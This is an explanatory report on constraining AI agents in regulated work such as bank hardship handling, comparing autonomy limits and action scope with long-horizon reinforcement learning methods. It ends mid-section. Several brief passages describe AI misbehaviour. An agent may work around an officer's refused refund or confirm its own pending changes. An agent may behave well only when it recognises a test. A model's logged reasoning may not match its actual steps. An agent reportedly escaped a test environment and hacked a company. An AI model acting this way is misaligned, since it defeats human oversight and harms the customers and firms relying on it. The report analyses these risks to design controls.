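# Limits on AI agents in finance, health care and other regulated work: restricted action against the gains of long-horizon reinforcement learning

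## Background: AI agents, reinforcement learning and regulated work

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Banks have begun to use such agents, and financial supervisors want to limit which actions an agent may take and how far it may go before a person reviews its work. These limits are in tension with the way developers now make agents more capable. In long-horizon reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt long tasks many times and strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good final result, so that the model learns to take many actions without help. The central question is whether a regulated firm can use the ability gained through this training without giving the agent the freedom it had during training.

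### Agents, steps and trajectories

Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. On its own, the model can only produce text, so an engineer turns it into an agent by connecting it to software tools, such as a database lookup or a payment function. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes the cycle that follows. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then an action. If the action calls a tool, the tool's output (the observation) is added to the text the model reads before its next turn. A "finish" action ends the run and returns the final answer.

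A step is one action that affects or queries something outside the model. Reasoning of any length does not count as a step. If an agent writes three pages about a borrower's income and then makes one database call, it has taken one step. Some papers instead count tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's text, and a run of twenty steps can contain many thousands of them.

The whole sequence of observations and steps in one run is a trajectory. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as

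$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is an output of the model, such as a tool call or the final answer, and each later $o_t$ is what came back from outside. The agent has no other view of the world. For this reason a survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), makes the choice of each action depend on the history, meaning everything the agent has so far observed and done, with any rewards along the way. A bank's agent that has read an account can tell that the March payment failed. It cannot tell that the borrower is in hospital unless somebody has recorded the fact or the agent has asked.

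### Learning from reward

An agent chooses its actions according to a rule called its policy, written $\pi$. Given a history, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, so the same agent may treat the same file differently on two occasions. In a language-model agent, the policy is encoded in the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than written out by a person.

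Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and feedback. The developer sets a task, lets the model run to the end and scores the outcome with a number, the reward. The training program then shifts the weights a little, so that actions from high-scoring trajectories become more probable and actions from low-scoring ones less so. Over many runs this raises the expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

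which is the average score over all the tasks in training and all the trajectories that the policy would produce on them. On long tasks the score usually comes only once. Rewards in such work are sparse, as *TAPO* (2026) notes, and give only a signal of success or failure at the end. A run of forty steps that ends well may earn a 1, and nothing in that number separates a careful step from a careless one that happened to do no harm.

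Financial supervisors have tended to describe a simpler form of reinforcement learning. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The glossary in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines reinforcement learning as a method in which an algorithm "chooses an action for each data point" and receives feedback on it. That definition fits a system that makes one decision per case. A long-horizon agent often receives feedback on a chain of actions as a whole, so a supervisor who asks how training scored one particular decision may find that no such score exists.

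### A bank's agent for borrowers in difficulty

Suppose a bank uses an agent to deal with customers who can no longer keep up with a loan. Under Australia's National Credit Code, a lender whose customer reports being unable to pay must consider changing the contract and must tell the customer its decision within a fixed time. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces the code, explains these duties in *NAB and AFSH penalised $15.5 million for failing customers facing financial hardship*. The lender might defer payments, lower them, allow an interest-only period, extend the term, reduce the interest rate or add the arrears to the loan. The bank's agent can read accounts, write letters, change repayment schedules, refund fees and pass cases to staff.

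Some of these actions are easy to take back and others are not. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and what it costs in practice to undo the result. Who authorised the action makes no difference. They separate drafts and pending records, which cost little to undo, from payments, final submissions and changes to authoritative records, which cost a lot. Applied to the bank's agent, the division looks like this:

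| Action | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|
| Read an account | There is nothing to undo, though nobody can take back an improper look at private data |
| Draft a letter | Yes |
| Send a letter asking for payslips | No, but a correction costs little |
| Send a letter refusing help | Only in part: a second letter can change the decision, not what happened in between |
| Enter a new repayment schedule as pending | Yes, until someone confirms it |
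| Put a new schedule into force | At a cost, since the borrower may already have relied on it |
| Refund a fee | At a cost, since the bank must reclaim money that the borrower may have spent |
| Pass the case to staff | Yes, with some loss of time |

A refusal letter can do the most damage of the consequential actions, even though it moves no money and leaves the contract unchanged. Fortune (2018) reported that a calculation error in an underwriting tool at the US bank Wells Fargo overestimated attorneys' fees for homeowners in foreclosure between March 2010 and April 2018. As a result, the bank refused a loan modification or repayment plan in 870 cases where the homeowner should have qualified, and about 545 of those homeowners lost their homes to foreclosure. A narrow automated system can therefore do irreversible harm without taking a long chain of independent actions, and can repeat the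 same mistake for years.

### What makes work regulated

Regulated work carries duties that most office work does not, and the main ones are much the same in banks and hospitals. A firm or a licensed professional, and often both, must answer for each decision, even when a machine does the task. The Financial Stability Board draft accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring of other machines, but says that financial institutions and individuals still "retain ultimate accountability".

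The firm must also be able to show that its method is sound, regardless of how a given decision turned out. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia case about a bank that answered hardship notices late or not at all, the contraventions included the lack of adequate systems, processes and controls. A reviewer can read a written procedure and judge whether its steps make sense, but a policy stored in weights has no such steps to read. The FSB draft lists the assessment of "conceptual soundness" among the things that complex AI makes harder.

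Firms must also keep records that let a third party, such as an auditor or a court, reconstruct what the firm did, on what information and under whose authority. The FSB draft suggests that firms using agents log the tools and data an agent used, its reasoning at each decision point and the final outcome. The logged reasoning is the weakest evidence of these. The draft cites research in which a language model described one set of steps to its user but may have used another.

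Finally, a person harmed by a decision must have a way to contest it and obtain redress. The FSB draft gives the example of a customer who appeals against an AI-assisted loan refusal. Wells Fargo customers received redress late, on a regulator's orders. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that the bank had improperly denied thousands of mortgage modifications over at least seven years and had known of the problem for years before addressing it. The CFPB ordered nearly $200 million in redress for mortgage customers alone.

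The FSB's practices are a set of non-binding options. Binding duties come from national law, and their details vary by country.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

Developers usually describe an agent by its success rate, the share of test tasks that it completes. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this rate is an estimate of $J(\pi)$, the quantity that training raises. The success rate is relevant to one of the duties above, since a method that fails often is hard to call sound, and the FSB draft calls for firms to test performance. It provides almost no evidence about whether an agent meets the other duties.

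A bank has a separate duty to answer each borrower who gives notice of hardship, so a prompt reply to one customer does not discharge its duty to another. National Australia Bank and a subsidiary failed to respond in time to 345 hardship applications between 2018 and 2023, because staff had misused a "reject" button in the bank's system and no message went out. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v National Australia Bank* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia ordered a penalty of 15.5 million Australian dollars for failure to give a written response within the statutory time. Human staff made these mistakes, and some rate of human error is expected, but the law still requires the bank to answer every case, including the ones that went wrong.

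Suppose the bank's agent handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 99% of them right. It mishandles the other hundred, and the success rate doesn't show how serious those errors are. If the reward records only success or failure, a letter that arrives a day late and a wrongly lost home both score 0. The success rate also doesn't show whether the failures share a cause. An agent that fails in a hundred unrelated cases scores 99%, and so does one that fails only self-employed borrowers with irregular income, in a year when a hundred of them apply. The bank with the second agent has denied a whole class of customers a legal protection, and it would discover this only by looking at individual cases.

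### The conflict

One argument for letting a capable agent work freely is that borrowers in hardship need timely help. A hardship case takes many steps: someone must read the accounts, notice what is missing, ask for it, wait, compare several ways of changing the loan, and write to the customer in time. If staff have to approve every step, cases queue up again, and delay harms customers and may break the law. Early help seems to work. In one case study in the Financial Stability Board draft, a large regional bank used machine learning to spot small-business borrowers whose cash flow was getting worse. In 2022 it identified, at least three months ahead, over 95% of the loans that went bad, and it kept over 80% of the at-risk borrowers it had identified out of default through measures such as new repayment schedules. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the account describes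 no comparison group and the models only raised alerts. But most banks could not give every struggling household that much staff time, and an agent might be able to do the work instead. Refusing to use a capable agent therefore also harms people, though they are harder to count than those harmed by an agent's mistakes. Safin and Balta, who mainly want to keep agents within bounds, accept that an agent under too tight a constraint offers negligible practical benefit.

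The case for restricting agents starts from the need for a person to answer for the result. Safin and Balta argue that as agents act more independently, the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker gets longer and more opaque, and errors become harder to reverse before they spread. Prior review cannot solve this problem, however thorough it is. With the eight kinds of action in the table, a run of thirty steps has $8^{30}$ possible sequences, more than $10^{27}$, even before counting differences in what the letters say or how large the refunds are. Most of these sequences are senseless and a good agent will never produce them, but the bank cannot show this by inspecting them. If ordinary software outside the model blocks any refund above a fixed sum, however, the bank can show that no refund will exceed that sum.

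The FSB's June draft proposed that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the board had dropped that line by October. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, the final guidance instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and can interpret a goal in a way the firm did not expect. A bank gives an experienced loan officer harder cases because good work on easy ones is some evidence of how the officer understands the job. That evidence is weaker for an agent if it can handle easy cases well while interpreting the goal differently from the bank. The story also mentions a July 2026 incident that had alarmed policymakers, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

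### Length of training and freedom in use

Both arguments tend to conflate the length of the tasks on which the developer trained the model, roughly the $T$ in the trajectory above, with the freedom that the bank grants it in use. A bank that buys the model usually cannot change how it was trained, but it can decide which tools the agent has, up to what amounts, and how many steps it may take before a person must intervene. Safin and Balta follow earlier work by Feng and colleagues in treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision, distinct from capability. A bank could take a model trained on tasks of several hundred steps and let it only read accounts and draft letters. It would be far more dangerous to connect a model trained on tasks of at most three steps to the payment system and leave it running overnight.

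Although the two are separate, ability acquired in one setting may not carry over to the other. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on histories, and the histories that occur in training shape that rule. Once the bank adds a loan officer who turns down a refund, asks for reasons and sends the file back two days later, the agent faces histories that it may never have encountered. It might carry on sensibly or lose track of the case. It might also look for another way to issue the refund that the officer has just refused, if training rewarded such persistence.

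## Limits on what an agent may do and limits on how long it acts alone

A bank can restrict its hardship agent by taking actions away from it or by making it stop sooner and wait for a person. Taking actions away narrows the agent's action scope, which is the set of actions it is technically able and permitted to take, with their limits of amount, data and counterparty. Making it stop sooner lowers its autonomy, which is how far it proceeds without a person deciding, approving or correcting. The bank can quantify autonomy by setting an autonomy limit, the largest number of steps the agent may take before a person must intervene.

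With $k$ kinds of action and an autonomy limit of $T$ steps, an agent can produce $k^T$ different sequences before anyone checks its work. For the hardship agent's eight actions and thirty steps, this is the $8^{30}$ of the previous section, or $2^{90}$. Removing four of the actions leaves $4^{30} = 2^{60}$ sequences, and keeping all eight but stopping the agent after twenty steps leaves $8^{20}$, which is also $2^{60}$. Each limit reduces the number of sequences about a billionfold, but they protect the bank differently. If refunds are among the four actions removed, the agent can never issue one, whereas an agent limited to twenty steps can issue a refund at the first step.

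Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises firms to consider limiting both what an agent may do and how long it acts alone. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's range of actions by the tools it may use and its permissions on them, and its autonomy by its instructions and how closely people are involved. By this definition, a detailed written procedure lowers an agent's autonomy even when nobody is watching, because people have already made most of the decisions.

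*Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, although autonomy is distinct from capability. A good score on such a benchmark shows at most how much an agent could do alone.

### Five levels of autonomy and five of scope

Graded scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built around the role left to the user. Applied to a hardship case, they look like this:

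| Autonomy level | Role of the person | In a hardship case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An officer runs the case and asks the agent to summarise an account |
| 2 | Collaborator | Officer and agent divide the file, and the officer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the officer which loan changes to compare |
| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares everything and waits for a signature before a new schedule takes effect |
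| 5 | Observer | The agent closes cases by itself and the officer reads the log |

Level 4 depends on approval triggers, the conditions under which an agent must obtain a person's approval, such as a refund above a set amount or an action that nobody can undo. Level 5 has no settled meaning. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an activity log and an emergency off-switch, while Safin and Balta, who adapted the scale for regulated work, let the observer intervene. A bank officer who notices one wrong refusal could correct it under Safin and Balta's definition, but under Feng and colleagues' definition would have to stop the agent's work on every case it is handling.

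A regulated firm should also check whether the "user" is a person. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so a system could be at level 4, with an approver for every consequential action, and involve no human.

Safin and Balta add a second scale, which they call agency, for what an agent can perceive and affect. It corresponds closely to action scope. The levels are cumulative, and the hardship agent of the previous section reaches the top one:

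| Scope level | What the agent can do | In a hardship case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and draft from text it is given | Draft a letter from a pasted file |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no outside access | Check a draft repayment plan for errors |
| 3 | Read outside sources | Read the borrower's accounts |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Enter a new schedule as pending |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Refund a fee, put a schedule into force, send a refusal |

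### Why more autonomy calls for a narrower scope

Safin and Balta argue that only some combinations of autonomy and scope are workable in practice, though in principle any level of one can go with any level of the other. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so it can complete a task reliably only if the model can handle the task unaided. A bank that wants the agent to work unattended must therefore narrow the agent's scope, but can widen it if it keeps an officer at every step. EU law also limits both autonomy and scope, since the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses and data protection law restricts what an agent may read.

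This argument rests on reliability, and Safin and Balta do not measure the trade-off. Their diagram of equally workable combinations is a sketch, not based on a formula. They also accept that a task that needs an approver under a weak model may be safe with only an observer under a stronger one. If so, a firm could give an agent more freedom because of the ability it gained in long-horizon training, but only if the agent has been shown to make fewer errors on the task in question.

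Feng and colleagues treat the two dimensions as independent, but one of their proposals suggests a connection. They want outside bodies to issue autonomy certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one set of tools in one environment, and it would have to be renewed if the agent gained a tool that can change a database. An assessor's approval of a level of autonomy for one scope would not automatically extend to a wider one.

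Current use is consistent with a trade-off. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to score 998,481 tool calls from its public API, separately for risk and autonomy. Only a few groups of similar calls scored high on both, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. But software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and the pattern may just reflect what early customers wanted to do. Anthropic also scored each call in isolation, so the figures don't measure the combined risk of a series of low-risk calls.

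### Three hard cases

An insulin controller runs all day and sets one number, the dose. It resembles an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can only use a calculator but does so in the background without supervision. They class that agent as low in agency and high in autonomy. On Safin and Balta's scale, however, the insulin controller's single action belongs at scope level 5, alongside an agent that files contracts unattended, because nobody can take back a dose. A cap on the dose makes the controller defensible, but the five levels do not record caps. A bank that describes an agent's scope by level alone therefore leaves out limits on amounts, which may matter more than the number of things the agent can do.

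An agent that can read everything but cannot write is easier to place, at scope level 3 and up to autonomy level 5. Safin and Balta consider this combination workable even under strict rules, because the agent cannot alter any record. Their example is an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings. Borrowers' accounts, unlike legislation, are not public, and IMDA lists access to sensitive data as a risk factor separate from the power to change anything. A read-only agent can also affect borrowers indirectly. If it ranks them by need and staff call only those at the top of the list, an error in the ranking can change who gets help.

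An agent that reads every account overnight without being asked, and changes none of them, is hard to place on a scale that combines scope and autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, defines five levels of allowed autonomy that run from a single local task to the operations of a whole organisation. At the second level, an agent only advises, and only when a person calls on it or is working with it. At the third, it carries out tasks under supervision. The overnight agent fits neither of these levels.

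The third case is an agent that can propose anything but needs approval for every step, which is the lowest possible autonomy limit. Feng and colleagues would place it at level 1, where an agent may suggest actions but can't execute any until the user approves. Yet the agent still decides what the officer gets to consider. If it never proposes an interest-only period, the officer may approve thirty sensible steps and never think of one. Approval also restrains an agent only while the approver is paying attention, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". An autonomy limit therefore shows how often a person can stop the agent, but it doesn't show who is directing the case.

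### Six ways to adjust an agent

Safin and Balta describe six tactics for moving an agent along the two scales, three of which change its autonomy. A checkpoint stops work at a fixed point until someone has checked it, however good the output looks. The bank might, for example, have an officer read every refusal before it goes out. In escalation, the agent itself hands a case to a person, for example when the payslips contradict the bank statements. Delegation instead raises autonomy, because a specialised sub-agent takes over a task that a person would otherwise have done.

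The remaining tactics change the scope. Tool provisioning adds or removes whole tools. Tool fencing leaves a tool in place but restricts its targets or values. For example, a refund tool might accept only the account in the current case and only amounts up to 50 dollars. The tool's own software enforces this limit, so it holds whatever the model attempts. Write staging keeps a change pending before it reaches the real record, so a change that would otherwise be hard to undo is easy to undo until somebody confirms it.

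Escalation is the least dependable of these, since it relies on the agent to notice when a task is beyond its ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and found that they lacked the self-model needed to recognise reliably when to defer to their owner. Anthropic, however, found that its coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but could not tell whether the agent stopped at the right moments. A checkpoint is safer when the bank knows in advance that it wants a decision reviewed, as with a refusal of hardship assistance.

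One of Safin and Balta's worked examples shows how a firm might loosen a limit. A public-sector organisation used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. At first, an expert approved every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the organisation dropped this requirement, and the agent now sends a document to an expert only when its confidence falls below a threshold. Safin and Balta report neither the accuracy nor the threshold, so the example doesn't show that the looser limit was safe.

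They class those emails as reversible because a colleague who receives the wrong document can forward it. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that should require approval. Both positions are reasonable, since the harm from a wrong message depends on who receives it. An internal note about a borrower and a refusal letter to the borrower may be sent with the same email tool, and a bank that sets limits by tool will treat them alike.

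It is usually better, then, to assign a position to each kind of action than to the agent as a whole. Dayos, an automation company whose case appears in IMDA's framework, did this for IT requests. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The hardship agent could likewise read and draft unattended, issue small refunds within set limits, enter schedules only as pending, and send no refusal without an officer's signature.

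### Osogami's autonomy limit

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes that governments regulate agents by the length of their autonomous operation. Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe rather than with bank errors. Existing rules often use training computation as a proxy for danger. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Osogami objects that much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computation done while it is running, which such a threshold misses. Since an agent affects the world through its actions, he would limit those directly. His argument runs as follows:

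1. People can vet single actions. Designers choose what an agent can do, so they can leave out launching a nuclear weapon and keep only actions that are acceptable when taken alone in a normal situation.
2. Nobody can fully observe the state of the world. Standard methods for safe reinforcement learning mark certain states as unsafe, but nobody knows which states lead to a global catastrophe. A usable rule must therefore work without knowing the state in which the agent starts.
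3. A series of acceptable actions can still lead somewhere unacceptable, and the number of dangerous series grows with length.
4. One extra step changes the risk only a little. Regulators should therefore permit $T$ consecutive steps only once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ steps carry very low risk.

A developer or deployer would file with a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take on its own, its autonomy limit with an explanation of how steps are counted, and empirical evidence that shorter sequences of steps are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment, with different limits for different types of agent.

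### Does the argument hold for a bank?

The claim that people can vet single actions is plausible for catastrophes, since few single office actions could cause one. It fails for a hardship agent because a refusal letter is a single action, sent in a normal situation. An autonomy limit of one step would not have prevented the wrongful refusals at Wells Fargo unless the person who intervened had redone the calculation. "Send a letter" also covers every possible letter, so approving the action in general barely limits what a borrower will read.

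The premise that states are unobservable is also weaker in finance, which here helps the bank. A bank records balances, payments and loan terms, so its software can allow a refund only if the account shows the fee, or stop all refunds once the day's total reaches a ceiling. Osogami's rule does not use such information, because he designed it to work when almost nothing is known. He concedes that requiring safety from every normal starting point may look overly conservative, but defends it as a practical compromise. A bank's records are never complete, but relying on step counts alone would waste the useful information they contain.

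The number of dangerous sequences grows with length by the same arithmetic as $k^T$, though Osogami notes that a longer sequence need not be more dangerous than a shorter one. The count does not show how many dangerous sequences an agent will produce, which depends on its policy. Ordinary mistakes can also accumulate more over longer runs, but that is a separate problem that depends on error rates.

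### What counts as a step

Osogami would count only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or dealings with people, and leaves the exact list open. Suppose the hardship agent has a limit of ten steps and reading an account counts as one. Reading a borrower's four accounts would use almost half the limit before the agent does anything else, and training the agent to finish within the limit would reward it for skipping the fourth account. If reading does not count, the agent can read every account in the bank without using a step.

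The length of an uninterrupted run is also an imperfect proxy for an agent's autonomy, according to Anthropic, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and several sub-agents can work at once.

A firm also has an incentive to define an agent's actions coarsely. If the bank wraps the whole procedure in a single tool called "resolve hardship case", an agent limited to one step can read the accounts, choose a remedy and write to the borrower. Osogami says every action on the list must be safe by itself, so a regulator could reject the coarse tool if it failed that test. He calls an agent "not yet fit for deployment" if its actions are too open-ended for anyone to check one by one.

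This works well where the list is short and the regulator competent, but it would exclude many agents, because a tool that runs arbitrary code can do many different things in one call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and included only products that can write to a computer and choose their own tools. Few of them could offer a regulator a list of actions that a person could vet one at a time.

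### From $T-1$ steps to $T$

The proposal depends most on the claim that safety at one length supports safety at the next. Osogami gives it a mathematical form. Let $g(z)$ be the unknown risk of a sequence $z$, which is acceptable if $g(z) \le 0$, and let $d$ measure how far apart two sequences are. He assumes that risk cannot change faster than distance:

$$|g(z) - g(z')| \le d(z, z')$$

If a sequence $z$ is safe by a margin $\varepsilon$, meaning $g(z) \le -\varepsilon$, then every sequence within distance $\varepsilon$ of it is acceptable. When distance is the difference in length and $\varepsilon = 1$, if a sequence of $T-1$ steps is safe by this margin, every sequence of $T$ steps is acceptable.

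The deduction is valid, but the assumption is much stronger than it looks. Two sequences of the same length are at distance zero, so the inequality implies that they carry the same risk, and reading an account ten times would be exactly as dangerous as issuing ten refunds. A more charitable reading applies the assumption only to the most dangerous sequence of each length, so that one more step never raises the worst possible risk by more than the margin.

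The hardship agent gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose it may both enter a pending schedule and confirm one. With a limit of one step, a person intervenes between the two actions and has the chance to look at every schedule before it takes effect. With a limit of two, the agent can confirm its own entry, which removes the check that made the pending layer useful. A perfect record at one step would include no case of the agent confirming its own entry, because the limit made that impossible.

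Osogami replies that his assumptions need empirical verification and that mathematics alone cannot guarantee real-world safety. He suggests running an agent at an accepted length for a period, after which its record can justify a longer one, and says developers could pool their evidence. But as he notes in another context, an agent may recognise a test and behave well during it, or behave well until a certain date. Such an agent would build up a spotless record at $T-1$, so that record would be weak evidence that a longer run is safe.

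Progress would also be slow. If each additional step needed one week of evidence, going from 10 steps to 1,000 would take 990 weeks, or about 19 years. Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomous capabilities. That delay is easier to defend when the danger is extinction than when borrowers who need an answer this month have to wait.

### Work divided among several agents

A limit on each agent's steps does little if a firm can add agents, since four agents with ten steps each can take forty steps on one file. Osogami therefore replaces the sequence with an action graph, which shows how the agents' actions feed into one another, and applies the same rule to its size. A graph of $N$ actions is acceptable once all graphs of $N-1$ actions are known to be very safe. If one program coordinates the agents, it can count their actions; otherwise the agents must report their actions to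 one another.

A bank can do this for its own agents. It becomes much harder if the bank's agent exchanges messages with one representing the borrower, such as a debt charity's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that interactions across organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The bank can count its own agent's steps but may never learn how many the other agent took. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

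Even a single agent can spread its work over several runs. If it stops at ten steps, saves its notes and starts again the next morning, the bank has to decide whether the step count resets. Osogami makes a similar argument against limits on running computation, because stored results make it unclear what counts as one run. The same objection applies to his own measure. Counting steps per borrower rather than per run would prevent such resets, provided the bank can link every action to a borrower's case.

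Finally, something has to stop the agent when it reaches the limit. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective and having the agent track its own actions, but lists reliable halting as an open question. For actions that pass through its own systems, a bank can use a simpler enforcement layer. This is ordinary software between the agent and those systems that counts calls and refuses any beyond the limit. IMDA prefers fixed controls of this kind to written instructions, which an agent may fail to follow.

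## How long-horizon reinforcement learning makes agents more capable

An agent under an autonomy limit may have gained part of its skill through long-horizon reinforcement learning in which nobody stopped it from acting. This training compares several attempts at the same long task and can reinforce an early step because of an effect that appears hundreds of steps later.

### One round of training

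A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whose arithmetic Zhou and Li (2026), in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, set out. One round runs as follows:

1. The training program starts the model several times on one task. The policy chooses actions by probability, so the attempts differ.
2. A program or a second model scores each result.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
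4. It adjusts the weights so that the steps in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less so.

The general formula for scoring a trajectory from step $t$ onwards is the discounted return,

$$G_t = \sum_{\ell=t}^{T} \gamma^{\ell-t}\, r_\ell$$

where $r_\ell$ is the reward at step $\ell$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it counts for less than 0.01, so an early step gets almost no credit for what it eventually leads to. According to Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, developers who give one checkable reward at the end typically set $\gamma = 1$. The first step then receives as much credit for the result as the last.

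GRPO turns the total reward $R_i$ of attempt $i$ into a group-relative advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. (In practice a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) Suppose the hardship agent attempts one practice case four times and only the first attempt ends in the right decision. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives:

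| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for payslips, offers a suitable deferral | 1 | +1.73 |
| Asks for payslips, offers a plan the borrower cannot afford | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refuses without asking for payslips | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reads the same account until time runs out | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes every step of the first attempt more probable, including any unnecessary ones, and every step of the second less probable, including the sensible request for payslips. That request still becomes more probable overall, because the successful attempt also contains it and has the larger advantage.

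GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, if a word's probability starts a round at 10%, raising it past 12% in that round does not improve the training objective any further. Ten rounds of 20% increases could still take it above 60%. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

### Why long tasks are hard to learn from

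When an agent receives only one reward at the end of each run, it needs a great many attempts to learn which steps helped. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, a developer would need about 5,000 attempts with the step and 5,000 without it to distinguish that effect from luck with reasonable confidence. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same correct action can receive different final rewards in different attempts, because every later action also affects the result, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

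The group's average also becomes a worse standard of comparison as the task goes on. An agent that has just found the key document is much more likely to succeed than it was at the start, but GRPO compares its result with the average from the start. In a search task with several turns, Jiang and colleagues found that this mismatch could grow as they allowed more turns, and that GRPO was stable on short interactions but became unstable on longer ones. Adding a second network to estimate the chance of success at each point makes training steadier but slows learning, because the second network must be trained too.

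The attempts in a group may also have no differences in reward to compare. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, all four attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. Every reward and advantage is then 0, so the group contributes nothing to learning which steps helped. Zhou and Li found that over 90% of steps under GRPO had zero advantage early in training on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### Longer time limits: KLong

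In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights on tasks that take hours. Their main test was PaperBench, in which an agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results. A judge model then grades the code against a detailed rubric.

These runs are too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so Liu and colleagues cut each trajectory into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the agent's reading of the paper at the front of each one. They first used the pieces to train the model to imitate thousands of successful runs by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Then they used reinforcement learning. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times, so they began with a two-hour limit and later raised it to four and then six hours. When time ran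 out, the judge graded whatever code existed.

| Training so far | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | 38.63 |
| Plus imitation on split trajectories | 55.92 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for 6.67 of the 23.96 points gained, or a little over a quarter. Imitation accounted for the rest and also taught the model to work for longer, raising the average run from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The final model scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking (51.31), an open model about ten times its size, but lower than the model it had imitated (69.75). The later scores may reflect more training as well as longer time limits.

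The ability carried over only weakly to other work. The final model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, compared with 304 for the version trained by imitation alone. It also completed 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7, and solved 23 of 300 security problems, up from 15. Chance could account for differences this small. A bank should therefore not assume that a model trained on long research tasks will handle long hardship cases equally well.

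### Rewards for milestones: MiRA

Another remedy is to reward progress along the way. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that complete tasks on websites. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in nearly half of their attempts, often by repeating actions that led nowhere. The paper's training method, MiRA, divides each task into subgoals and gives the agent extra reward for reaching them. A larger model checks whether the agent has reached each subgoal.

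MiRA draws on an older technique, potential-based reward shaping, which replaces the reward $r_t$ with

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

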